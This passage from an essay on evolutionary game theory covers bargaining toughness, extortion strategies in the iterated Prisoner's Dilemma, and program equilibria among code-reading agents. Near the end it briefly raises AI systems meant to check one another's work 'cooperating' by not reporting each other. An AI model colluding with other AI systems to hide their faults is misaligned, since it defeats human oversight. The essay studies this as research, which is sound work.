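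At that point insisting on 5 is no longer a handicap. Suppose a few fair types, who insist on exactly 5, appear among the 10s. Let *f* be their share of the population and *r* the share that is still responsive. A fair type gets 5 from fair and responsive types, so it averages 5(*f* + *r*). A 10 earns only from responsive types and averages 10*r*. Fair types therefore do better as soon as they outnumber the responsive ones, and they can take over the population from a very small start. Responsive types could not do this alone, because they get only 5 from one another while the 10s get 10 from them.

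The same comparison explains why the fair types must be in the majority. In a population of only fair and responsive types, everyone earns 5. If *r* is the share of responsive types, a newcomer demanding the whole pie earns 10*r*, so it fails if *r* is below one half. A newcomer demanding 7 earns only 7*r*, so it fails unless *r* is above 5/7.

The fair type only partly matches either of the two characters that this inquiry compares. Like a ruthless agent, it never yields and would rather get nothing than accept 4, but it never takes more than half from anyone. The more accommodating responsive type is the one that makes greed profitable. Ellingsen (1995), in an earlier working paper with the same title, described the problem as "flexibility attracts greediness". Danielson similarly accused unconditional cooperators of feeding the cheats.

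### How secure is the even split?

Neutral stability protects a fair population only weakly. Fair and responsive types earn the same when they meet only each other, so chance can change the balance between them. The balance also changes when a few 7s appear in a mostly fair population. The 7s soon die out, but until they do, a responsive type gets 3 from each one it meets and a fair type gets nothing. Responsive types benefit from the fair types' resistance to greed without sharing the loss, so they become slightly more common each time.

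Dawid and Dermietzel simulated a population in which new types keep appearing. Their 100 agents bargained with random partners for 50,000 rounds, under a slightly different rule that split any unclaimed part of the pie between the two players in proportion to their demands. Occasionally agents copied someone more successful, with a 1 per cent chance of adopting a random strategy instead. When all the available strategies were obstinate, the population quickly settled on demanding half and stayed there.

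Adding the responsive strategy made the even split much less secure. In one run, nearly everyone was a fair type until shortly before round 20,000, when a few agents began demanding only 2 out of 10. Responsive types could take the remaining 8 from these agents, and the responsive types became more common. Bargains still ended in even splits, so the population seemed as orderly as before. Around round 23,000, random changes produced a few agents who demanded all 10. They spread quickly among the responsive types, eliminated both the responsive and the fair types, and then could not agree with each other.

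The population took almost 10,000 rounds to recover. At times it contained agents with matching unequal demands, such as 7 and 3. Responsive types did well among these agents, which brought back the greedy types and caused another collapse. The cycle ended only when fair types happened to become common after a collapse.

How well agents could observe one another's success made a large difference. In one set of simulations, all the agents updated their strategies together every 50 rounds. When each copied the best performer among five others, the average payoff was equivalent to 2.97 from a pie of 10. When each copied the best performer in the whole population, it was 4.6, close to the maximum of 5. Periods of disagreement after a collapse were shorter in the second case because the whole population moved quickly from one strategy to another until it reached the fair one. The size of this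 benefit varied with how often agents updated and whether they did so together, but observing more agents reduced unequal demands in seven of the eight comparisons. Observing which strategies succeed therefore has a different effect from seeing whom one is dealing with, which made the responsive strategy, and so the collapses, possible.

These simulations depend on a steady supply of agents who demand everything, which arises because a mutation was as likely to produce that strategy as any other. If such agents appeared less often, the even split would probably last longer, but nothing in the model would make it permanent.

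### When nobody knows how big the pie will be

Ellingsen got a different result when the size of the pie was uncertain enough. Responsive types then survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some bargains end in conflict.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the pie be 6 or 14 with equal probability, so it is still 10 on average. Obstinate types must fix their demand before they know the pie's size, while responsive types can see both the pie and the opponent. Two obstinate agents who each demand 5 reach a deal only when the pie is 14, so each averages 2.5. A responsive newcomer facing one of them gets 1 from the small pie and 9 from the large one, for an average of 5, so responsive types spread.

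Responsive types can then be invaded by an obstinate type that always demands 6, which is the whole of a small pie and nearly half of a large one. Two obstinate types can share a large pie but not a small one, so they average 3 from each other. If a proportion *g* of the population is obstinate, obstinate types average 6 − 3*g* and responsive types average 5 − *g*. The population settles where these are equal, with half of each type and everyone averaging 4.5. One meeting in eight then ends in conflict, because two obstinate types meet over a small pie.

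Greedier types can't enter this population. Anyone who demands more than 6 loses every small pie, because even a partner willing to give way has too little to give. A type that demands 8 averages only 4, and one that demands 14 averages 3.5. A type that insists on 5 does no better, averaging 3.75. When the size of the pie was known, by contrast, a greedier type lost nothing against a responsive partner, so there was always room for a larger demand.

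Uncertainty doesn't always favour flexible types. Khan reports that in Ellingsen's model, some disturbance to the size of the pie leaves only fair types in a stable population. The effect of uncertainty evidently depends on its size or form.

### Why toughness might settle at a moderate level

Ellingsen's obstinate types hold to a fixed demand. In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (2004), the economists Aviad Heifetz and Ella Segev studied people whose toughness varies by degree. Experimenters find an "endowment effect" and a "self-serving bias" in negotiations, in which people seem to adopt a tougher state of mind when they have to stand up to someone. Heifetz and Segev asked whether such a bias could survive selection if it distorts people's judgement of their own interests.

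In the model set out in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004), selection can favour toughness, provided the opponent sees it. A seller and a buyer each place a value between $0 and $100 on an item, and neither knows the other's value. A seller with a toughness of $10 believes during the bargaining that the item is worth $10 more to her than it really is, and a tough buyer believes that it is worth less to him. Each can see how tough the other is. Selection, however, depends on their actual gains, measured by the values they hold outside the negotiation.

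In the paper's main example, the buyer and seller submit sealed bids and trade at the midpoint if the buyer has offered at least as much as the seller asked. Even without toughness, the seller asks for more than her value and the buyer usually offers less than his. They trade only when the item is worth at least $25 more to him than to her. If the seller has a toughness of $10, she asks for $7.50 more than she otherwise would. The buyer knows this and offers $2.50 more to avoid losing the deal. If they trade, the price is $5 higher, but the item must now be worth at least $32.50 more to him than to her.

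A seller does best with a toughness of about $11 against a buyer with none. Her average gain rises by about 5 per cent, from $7.03 to $7.41 per meeting, while the buyer's falls by about 30 per cent, from $7.03 to $4.94. Toughness settles at a moderate level because any more would cost her more in lost sales than she would gain from higher prices.

If buyers and sellers are both under selection, each ends up with a toughness of $10. Both are then worse off than if neither had been tough, because the probability of a trade falls from 28 to 18 per cent and their combined gain per meeting from $14.06 to $10.80. Heifetz and colleagues compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each side does better by being tough if the other's disposition stays the same. They report that the population reaches these levels from a wide range of starting points, under any process that makes materially successful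 dispositions more common.

The result applies to bargaining rules that leave a fair chance of reaching deals with modest gains. Other rules can make toughness unprofitable. Toughness disappears if the rules prohibit a sale unless the item is worth at least $50 more to the buyer than to the seller, but such a rule also prevents many worthwhile trades. It also disappears if each party already owns half of the item and either may end up buying the other's share, because exaggerating the item's value helps a seller but hurts a buyer. Paying both parties for completing a deal increases toughness, because there is more to win by being tough. With a payment of $33 each, toughness rises from $10 to about $17.

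Toughness is one way in which agents can benefit from wanting something other than their own gain. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel proved in *What to Maximize If You Must* that in almost every game, for almost any way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of distortion benefits the player because of how opponents respond. Selection therefore would not produce agents that simply maximise their own payoffs, and this can remain true when others see preferences imperfectly. The theorem doesn't imply that ruthless distortions do better than kind ones. That depends on the game, and in these bargaining games toughness helps because it induces the other side to concede.

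### What if the toughness is hidden?

A seller gets no benefit from toughness that the buyer can't see. The buyer has no reason to raise his offer, and the seller does worse by asking for more, since her ordinary asking price was already the best reply to his ordinary offer.

Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that selection in the Ultimatum Game eliminates responders who are committed to rejecting low offers when the proposer can't directly observe their commitment.

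Suppose a proposer has 10 to divide, soft responders accept any offer, and tough responders reject offers below 5. If the proposer can't tell them apart, both types receive the same offers. An offer of 5 gives either type 5, but an offer of 1 gives the soft type 1 and the tough type nothing. The tough type never earns more and sometimes earns less. Even when there are enough tough responders to make proposers generous, soft responders receive the same generous offers without having to reject any. But if the proposer can see which type it faces, it offers 5 to tough responders and 1 to soft ones, so tough responders earn more and selection favours them.

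The same reasoning applies to demands above a fair share. If a responder is visibly committed to rejecting anything less than 9, a proposer who cares only about money will offer 9 and keep 1. In Ellingsen's game, types who demand that much eventually meet others who won't give way. Here the proposer can only respond to the commitment it sees, so the responder can demand any amount that leaves the proposer better off than it would be with no deal.

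Toughness can also survive in other games. Poulsen found that it persists in a two-stage version of the Nash demand game, where players may waste almost all of the surplus. Konrad and Morath (2016), in *Bargaining with incomplete information*, studied take-it-or-leave-it offers in small populations and found that responders evolve to reject some offers that would have left them better off. Trade breaks down more often than it would among players who maximised their payoffs.

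Population size matters because selection rewards doing better than others, and in a small group a player can do that by making the others poorer. In a population of five, a responder who accepts 1 out of 10 gives the proposer 9, which raises the average of the other four by 2.25. The responder gains 1 and so falls behind. In a population of 100, the others' average rises by only about 0.09, so the responder gets ahead by accepting. This kind of spite doesn't depend on anyone seeing it in advance. It may also apply to war. Konrad and Morath (2015) modelled small sets of players, such as the countries of one region, and found that evolved preferences lead them to reject peaceful divisions of resources more often and fight instead.

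The even split, by contrast, doesn't require inspection. Khan modelled people who can't read their opponents but respond by some rule to a sample of earlier demands. The only restriction on the rule is that if everyone in the sample demanded the same share, the person must demand either that share or what it leaves. Many rules can coexist, but the only neutrally stable state is one in which everyone demands half. Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations also reached an even split when every agent was obstinate and none could adapt to an opponent.

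Inspection can still help get rid of unfair customs. Suppose that 4/7 of a population always demands 7 and 3/7 always demands 3. Both types average 3, and a newcomer who insists on 5 averages only about 2.1, so the custom can persist. A responsive newcomer gets 3 from the 7s and 7 from the 3s, for an average of about 4.7, so the responsive type spreads at the expense of both. Its spread then leaves the population open to greedier types.

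When both sides can hold firm over a pie of known size, selection favours insisting on half, and demands for more succeed only while enough bargainers give way. Where a tougher stance loses some deals even with willing partners, as in the sale, moderate toughness survives. That moderate toughness and the success of Poulsen's tough responders both depend on the other side seeing the disposition and making a better offer. A bargainer with unlimited greed does best against someone who can see that the bargainer won't yield and who cannot commit to refusing.

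## Can extortionate agents spread once they meet one another?

The unyielding bargainers described so far made one demand, and the other side either met it or lost the deal. When the same two agents interact repeatedly, an extorter can apply pressure more gradually, by making each round a little worse for a partner that cooperates less. The partner only has to notice which of its own choices leave it better off, and doesn't need to read the extorter's code or character.

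Researchers had studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for decades, and its best-known strategy was tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move and so treats both players alike. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson proved that one player can also use an extortionate strategy to impose an unequal split of the payoffs.

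### A fixed ratio

In each round, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The strategies consist of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round: both cooperated, only the opponent defected, only the player itself defected, or both defected. An extorter chooses the four numbers so that, over a long match,

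extorter's average − 1 = *χ* × (opponent's average − 1),

whatever the opponent does. The 1 is what each would get from constant mutual defection, and *χ* (chi) is the extortion factor.

With *χ* = 3, one suitable set of probabilities is 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. Suppose the opponent always cooperates. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of every 11 on average. The opponent gets 3 in those rounds and nothing in the other four, which averages 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter gets 3 seven times and 5 four times, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The same four probabilities produce the following results against less generous opponents:

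| How often the opponent cooperates | Opponent's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The victim can always do better by cooperating more, but the extorter gains three times as much from each improvement. In general, the most the victim can earn is (12 + 3*χ*)/(2 + 3*χ*), and the extorter then earns (2 + 13*χ*)/(2 + 3*χ*). As *χ* rises, the extorter's payoff approaches 4.33 and the victim's approaches 1, which is what the victim could get by always defecting. A very greedy extorter therefore gives its victim almost no reason to cooperate. When *χ* is 1, both players earn the same amount, and tit for tat is one of the strategies that produce this result.

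A long memory doesn't help the victim. Press and Dyson proved that against an opponent who remembers only the last round, any strategy that uses a longer history gives the same average scores as some strategy that also remembers only the last round.

### Why the victim gives in

Press and Dyson distinguished two kinds of victim. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its play to raise its own score without considering how the extorter might respond. In their simulations with *χ* = 5, such players improved their scores in small steps and always ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 while the extorter scored 3.94. A player with a "theory of mind" realises that the extorter could change its strategy, so it may refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, in the hope of better terms. The game then becomes an Ultimatum Game with the extorter as the proposer.

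Refusal can bring better terms only if the extorter is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, the victim only hurts himself by resisting. Inspection could therefore help an extorter by showing the victim that resistance won't change her strategy. A laboratory experiment with people and computer opponents fits this prediction. According to *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when matches were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. People eventually cooperated about as often with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones.

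### When extorters meet

Two extorters with *χ* = 3 each insist on gaining three times as much as the other. Both can succeed only if both gain nothing, so each earns 1. The four probabilities lead to the same result because the last one is 0, which means that once both players have defected in the same round, neither ever cooperates again.

In Press and Dyson's (2012) online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"*, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak raised the problem that a successful strategy spreads, so its users meet one another more often. They also objected to the word "evolutionary", because evolution happens to populations and Press and Dyson's victims adapt as individuals.

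Suppose a population contains only extorters with *χ* = 3 and players that always cooperate. A single extorter earns 3.73, while the cooperators earn 3 from one another. If a proportion *x* are extorters, they average *x* + 3.73(1 − *x*) and the cooperators average 1.91*x* + 3(1 − *x*). The two averages are equal when *x* is 4/9, with everyone earning about 2.5. As in the Hawk-Dove game, extorters spread until they meet each other too often to do better than the cooperators. This mixture doesn't last if other strategies can enter, because a constant defector would earn 1 from the extorters and 5 from the cooperators, for an average of about 3.2.

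In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund studied a wider range of strategies and found that extortion helps populations move from defection to cooperation. A population of constant defectors can last a long time because a lone cooperator does badly among them. An extorter among defectors earns 1, as they do, so extorters can become common by chance. Once defectors are rare, extorters lose to Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move if it scored well and switches if it didn't. Pavlov players cooperate with one another, and the population ends up cooperating. Tit for tat can also move a population out of defection, so cooperation doesn't depend on extorters.

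When the simulations allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, selection favoured extorters only in very small populations, of up to about ten players with the payoffs used. Spite is an advantage in small groups, as in Konrad and Morath's bargaining model. In larger groups, extorters do too badly against one another for selection to favour them.

### Coercers that win their matches and die out

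Press and Dyson also found strategies that fix the opponent's score at any level from 1 to 3, instead of fixing a ratio. In the online discussion, Press suggested that two players who both understood these strategies could make an enforceable treaty. Each would hold the other's score at 3 and lower it for a time if the other cheated. Neither could gain by cheating, because neither would control its own score.

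In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2013), Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze tested a harsher version, a coercive strategy that holds every opponent to an average payoff of 2. Its four probabilities of cooperating are 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Against Pavlov, the coercer earns 27/11, or about 2.45, while Pavlov gets 2. The coercer therefore wins every long match, but Pavlov drives it to extinction.

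The reason is that two Pavlov players earn 3 from each other, while two coercers hold each other to 2. If a proportion *x* of the population are coercers, the averages are:

- coercers: 2*x* + 2.45(1 − *x*)
- Pavlov: 2*x* + 3(1 − *x*)

Pavlov earns more whenever *x* is below 1. Simulations with 1,024 players gave the same result whether coercers made up 40 or 60 per cent of the population at the start.

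Coercers displace players that always cooperate, since they earn 3.67 from each. They also slightly outperform a very forgiving strategy that Adami and Hintze call the "general cooperator", earning 2.125 from it while it earns 2.11 from other general cooperators. But this advantage disappeared when strategies could mutate. A coercer's mutant offspring usually lack the exact combination of probabilities that makes coercion work, and the population evolved into general cooperators even when it started with only coercers.

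### Coercers that recognise one another

Adami and Hintze then gave the coercers a tag, a visible mark by which they could recognise their own kind. Tagged coercers cooperate with each other and coerce everyone else. Against constant defectors, the player in each row earns:

| | Against tagged coercer | Against constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged coercer | 3 | 0.75 |
| Constant defector | 2 | 1 |

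If *x* is the proportion of coercers, they do better than defectors when 3*x* + 0.75(1 − *x*) is more than 2*x* + (1 − *x*). This simplifies to *x* > 0.25(1 − *x*), so coercers take over if they start with more than 20 per cent of the population and die out if they start with less. Once common, they are evolutionarily stable against defectors. Without the tag, they would lose to defectors from any starting share.

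Adami and Hintze also gave the opponents the ability to recognise their own kind. These opponents still defect against coercers and take 2 from them, but now earn 3 instead of 1 from one another. Coercers then need more than 9/13 of the population, or about 69 per cent. Applying the same calculation to two other kinds of opponent gives the full range:

| Opponents | What a coercer earns from one | What they earn from one another | Share that tagged coercers need |
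|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | 3.67 | 3 | Any |
| Constant defectors | 0.75 | 1 | More than 20% |
| Pavlov | 2.45 | 3 | More than 35% |
| Defectors that cooperate with their own kind | 0.75 | 3 | More than 69% |

Coercion does not help tagged players spread among constant defectors. A tagged player that defected against outsiders would earn 1 from each of them instead of 0.75, and each outsider would earn 1 instead of 2. Tagged players would then do better than the defectors from any starting share. The tag is useful because it lets its bearers cooperate with one another, and coercion adds to their earnings only when outsiders cooperate.

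Adami and Hintze expected a tag's advantage to be short-lived. Opponents might evolve to copy the tag, and a defector with a copied tag could score 5 against every coercer that cooperated with it. The coercers would then have to agree on a new tag, which opponents could also copy. Opponents might also evolve longer memories and learn to recognise coercers from how they play.

### Recognition from play alone

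A player can try to recognise its own kind without a tag by watching the other player's moves. Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014), in *The Art of War*, designed an "information player" that spends the first ten rounds with each new opponent choosing the moves that reveal most about the opponent's strategy. Another information player would choose the same moves, so a different move identifies an outsider, usually within three rounds. If 5 per cent of moves are random errors, recognition takes longer, but after ten rounds an information player can pick out 97 of 99 outsiders of the hardest type to detect and still has a 90 per cent chance of recognising one of its own kind.

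An information player cooperates with its own kind and does whatever best improves its relative position against everyone else. It usually cooperates with outsiders while information players are rare and defects against outsiders once information players are common. A newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage would have a 1 per cent chance of taking over a population of 100. A single information player was about twice as likely as that to take over a population of Pavlov players, and about 51 times as likely to take over one of extorters. Tit for tat took over a population of 40 information players once in about 10,000 trials, but no strategy tested took over a population of 100 information players. Information players also quickly learn to exploit unconditional cooperators.

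Something similar happened in a much larger tournament, where nobody had designed the winners to recognise anyone. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran 204 strategies against one another. From the record of each match, they estimated a player's four probabilities of cooperating and measured how far these were from the nearest extortionate set. This let them detect extortion by players with longer memories and by players that extorted only some of their opponents.

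| Strategy | Rank by score | Matches won | Average score per round | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved strategy | 1 | 23% | 2.94 | 9% |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 0% | 2.64 | 16% |
| Extorter with *χ* = 2 | 200 | 85% | 1.82 | 65% |
| Constant defector | 203 | 93% | 1.81 | 80% |
| Handshake | 204 | 87% | 1.81 | 74% |

Extorters with *χ* = 4 and *χ* = 3 came 201st and 202nd. They beat most of their opponents but scored badly because many of their matches ended in mutual defection. The highest scorers cooperated with each other but extorted several of the weaker strategies. Earlier researchers had trained these players to maximise their scores, and the training evidently produced both behaviours. When Knight and colleagues started a population with equal numbers of each strategy and applied the replicator dynamics, only high-ranking strategies survived.

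Handshake came last in the tournament even though it can recognise copies of itself. It opens with a fixed sequence of moves, then cooperates with players that opened the same way and defects against everyone else. This helps little when hardly any other players share its opening. Similarly, Adami and Hintze's tagged coercers fail against defectors when they make up less than a fifth of the population. The evolved strategies did better because they cooperated with any strong player, whether or not it was a copy of themselves.

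### Extorters that never meet

Extorters don't need to recognise one another if they never deal with one another. Hilbe and colleagues considered games between two separate populations, such as hosts and their microbes, buyers and sellers, or rulers and subjects. A host that extorts its microbes never plays against another host, so extortion can spread among hosts without reducing what each earns.

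Once the microbes always cooperate, the hosts are tempted to always defect, which would get them 5 a round. But the microbes would then stop cooperating, so extortion lasts only if the hosts are slow to change. In the simulations, neither side could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first by adapting to their hosts, but the hosts eventually became extorters and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. Biologists call this advantage to the slower-evolving side the Red King effect.

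A similar difference in speed can occur within a single learning system. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a team at Google trained neural networks to play matches of 100 rounds. Each network adapts to its opponent during a match, and more slowly between matches, as training adjusts its weights. The team trained one network against a wide range of fixed strategies until it could work out the best reply to each during the match. They then froze its weights and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort the first by taking advantage of how readily it adapted.

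Two of these extorters then trained against each other. By Press and Dyson's arithmetic they should have scored 1 each, but they learned to cooperate. Each could still adapt during a match, so each pushed the other towards cooperating, and training reinforced the change. An extorter with four fixed probabilities can't adapt like this. The bad outcome for two extorters therefore depends on both being rigid, but that rigidity also makes it pointless for their victims to resist.

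Weis and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the networks whom they were facing. Networks that trained half the time against other learners and half the time against fixed strategies learned to cooperate if they had to work out the opponent's identity from its play, but ended up defecting against each other if they were told it at the start of each match. They no longer had to learn to adapt during a match, so neither could push the other towards cooperation. Recognition had the opposite effect on Adami and Hintze's coercers, but these already had a rule to cooperate with their own kind. The networks had to learn what to do with the information. When they faced a fellow learner, they were also told only that it was one, not how it would respond to cooperation, which its code might have revealed.

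Extorters also need partners who will tolerate them, and language models differ in how readily they do. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models in 30-round matches against extortionate and generous strategies. Models trained to follow instructions often kept cooperating with opponents who exploited them. Models trained to reason at length tended to chase immediate gains, but a brief reminder to consider their total payoff made several of them cooperate more conditionally. By contrast, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that language models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies and retaliated when provoked. An extorter would do well in a population of the more compliant models.

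### Would reading code make recognition last?

Code that determines an agent's behaviour is harder to fake than a tag, which is separate from the behaviour it signals. A defector can't copy a coercer's whole program and still defect where the coercer would cooperate. Reading the code could also save time. Lee and colleagues' information players spend ten rounds probing their opponents, and Knight and colleagues suspected that identifying some strategies from their play would take many more. A program that can tell from the code that it is facing a copy of itself can cooperate from the first move.

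The effect of readable code on extortion depends on who can read whose. In this example, extorters have *χ* = 3 and cooperate with each other if they can read code. If only extorters can read code and everyone else always cooperates, extorters earn 3 against each other and 3.73 against cooperators. Cooperators earn 1.91 against extorters and 3 against each other, so extorters take over from any starting share.

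If other agents can read code but extorters can't, the others can cooperate with each other and refuse to cooperate with extorters. Extorters then earn 1 from everyone, including one another, and die out whatever their starting share of the population.

If both types can read code, extorters get an average payoff of 3*x* + (1 − *x*) and refusers get *x* + 3(1 − *x*), where *x* is the proportion of extorters. Whichever type starts with more than half of the population takes over, so neither type can spread when it starts out rare.

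However, some agents might read an extorter's code correctly and still give in. They would earn 1.91 from each extorter they met, while a refuser would earn 1. The two types do equally well when there are no extorters, but each time a few appear, the agents that give in become more common relative to refusers. Ellingsen's responsive types gain on fair ones in the same way. Once more than about 73 per cent of the population would give in, a new extorter earns more than the 3 that everyone else gets, and extortion can spread even though every agent can recognise an extorter from its code.

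## What wins when programs read each other's code?

The extorters in the last example could read code, but their response to it was fixed in advance. In a program game, players submit programs that read each other's code, and each player designs how their program responds. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used the name "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The players may meet only once, with no reputation to protect and no later rounds in which to retaliate.

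### Cooperating with a copy, and cooperating on proof

In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest program that cooperates safely checks whether the other program's code is identical to its own, then cooperates if it is and defects if it isn't. Two such programs cooperate, and neither player gains by switching, because any other program would meet with defection. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots written slightly differently defect against each other, so in a population with several versions, each version would always defect against the others.

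Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. No program can exploit it, provided that its rules of proof never prove anything false. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent.

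Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a formal system can prove that a certain statement is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Let the statement be that both FairBots cooperate. Anyone can verify from their code that a proof of this statement would make them both cooperate. A proof therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

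The program's default matters a lot. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Although this rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, two CupodBots defect against each other by the same reasoning, because a proof that they defect would make them defect.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot. DupocBot is a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, and it defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates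 with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and it exploits CupodBot's cooperation.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone. Barasz and colleagues considered this a waste and designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a constant defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots but exploits unconditional cooperators, much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. They defended this with the example of a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not making the host sicker, though nobody feels obliged to help it spread in return.

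They also found that no program of this kind can be the best reply to every other one. If two such programs behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. How well a program does therefore depends on which other programs are around.

### Equilibria held up by threats

The same devices that protect cooperation can protect a very unequal bargain. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it, a combination of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by some choice of actions, possibly random, and each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

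The second condition is weak. In the example of the target that holds 10, the threatener can do damage that leaves the target with 2, though it loses 1 itself. The target can hold the threatener down to 0 by refusing to pay. Any payment from 0 to 8 therefore meets both conditions.

Suppose the threatener's program does the damage unless it reads a program that pays 7, and the target's program pays 7 only if it reads that exact program. The target keeps 3. If its owner submitted a program that didn't pay 7, the target would suffer the damage and end up with 2 at most. The threatener's owner can't improve on 7, because the target pays nothing to any other program. But a payment of zero is also an equilibrium, because the target's program can refuse to pay no matter what it reads, and then the threatener does best to do no damage.

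Even the Prisoner's Dilemma allows this. With the payoffs from the repeated game (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 when only one defects), one program can defect with 60 per cent probability against a partner that always cooperates, and always defect against any other. It then earns 4.2 on average and its partner 1.2. Cooperating is still the partner's best reply, because any other program would earn at most 1. Raising the probability to two thirds gives 4.33 and 1, the same split that the most extortionate of Press and Dyson's strategies approach, but without repeated rounds.

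These bargains depend on recognising an exact text, so they are as brittle as CliqueBot. Cooper and colleagues studied more robust programs that run each other's code instead of comparing it. The basic version cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The small probability prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. When the opponent is a large neural network, simulation is more practical than searching for proofs, because a program may be unable to prove anything about the network.

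Cooper and colleagues showed that if the programs share a source of random numbers, a more elaborate version can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each player strictly above its minimax. These include the 7 and 3 above, so sturdier programs don't get rid of the unequal equilibria. Because the theorem allows such a wide range of payoffs, we can't use it to predict which programs would become common.

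### Eight programs under selection

Duclaux and colleagues addressed that question for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave each of two cooperators 2, each of two defectors 0, a lone defector 3 and its victim −1. They then put eight programs under the replicator dynamics, starting from 1,000 random mixtures:

| Program | Cooperates if | Runs in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it | 1,000 |
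| TitForTatBot | the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot | 985 |
| CooperateBot | always | 962 |
| CupodBot | it finds no proof that the opponent will defect against it | 0 |
| DBot | the opponent would defect against DefectBot | 0 |
| EBot | the opponent would defect against DefectBot, and would cooperate with CooperateBot or EBot | 0 |
| OBot | the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 |
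| DefectBot | never | 0 |

The game among these programs has three groups of equilibria. In one, everyone cooperates, and in another, everyone defects. The third is a single mixture of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot in which both sides cooperate in 11 of every 18 meetings. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation.

Full cooperation requires DupocBot, which has a share of at least one ninth in every fully cooperative equilibrium. None of the other programs earns more against DupocBot than DupocBot earns against itself. Despite its name, TitForTatBot has no past moves to copy. It checks how an opponent would play against a program that always cooperates, and defects if the opponent would exploit that program. EBot exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with copies of itself, but it also cooperates with TitForTatBot and DupocBot while they defect against it.

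Unconditional cooperators survived in most runs, whereas Danielson's reciprocal cooperators drove them out. This may be partly because PrudentBot was not among the eight programs. But PrudentBot might not do well with limited proof length, since whether it would cooperate with its own copy depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

The same problem affects DupocBot's meetings with DBot and EBot. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that DupocBot would not find the proof it needs in either case. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation and 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped.

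Another test tried to undermine DupocBot by adding two "trolls", which cooperate with everyone except one named program, to the original eight programs. The troll aimed at DupocBot helps the defectors, because DefectBot scores 3 against it and DupocBot scores 0. Even so, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. All of them did when a second program that cooperates on proof was added, because the troll cooperates with that program.

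This is strong evidence that selection among readable programs favours conditional cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least for small collections of programs. It is weaker evidence that selection favours kindness in general, because programs that treat one another well can still harm a third party. For example, Duclaux and colleagues were interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work, where two agents "cooperate" by not reporting each other.

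### How much must a program see?

In a second set of simulations, each program received only a hint about its opponent. The hint gave a probability for each of the eight programs, with the highest probabilities going to those most like the real opponent. A program cooperated if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with was high enough, and Duclaux and colleagues called this threshold the program's caution. They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the hint removes.

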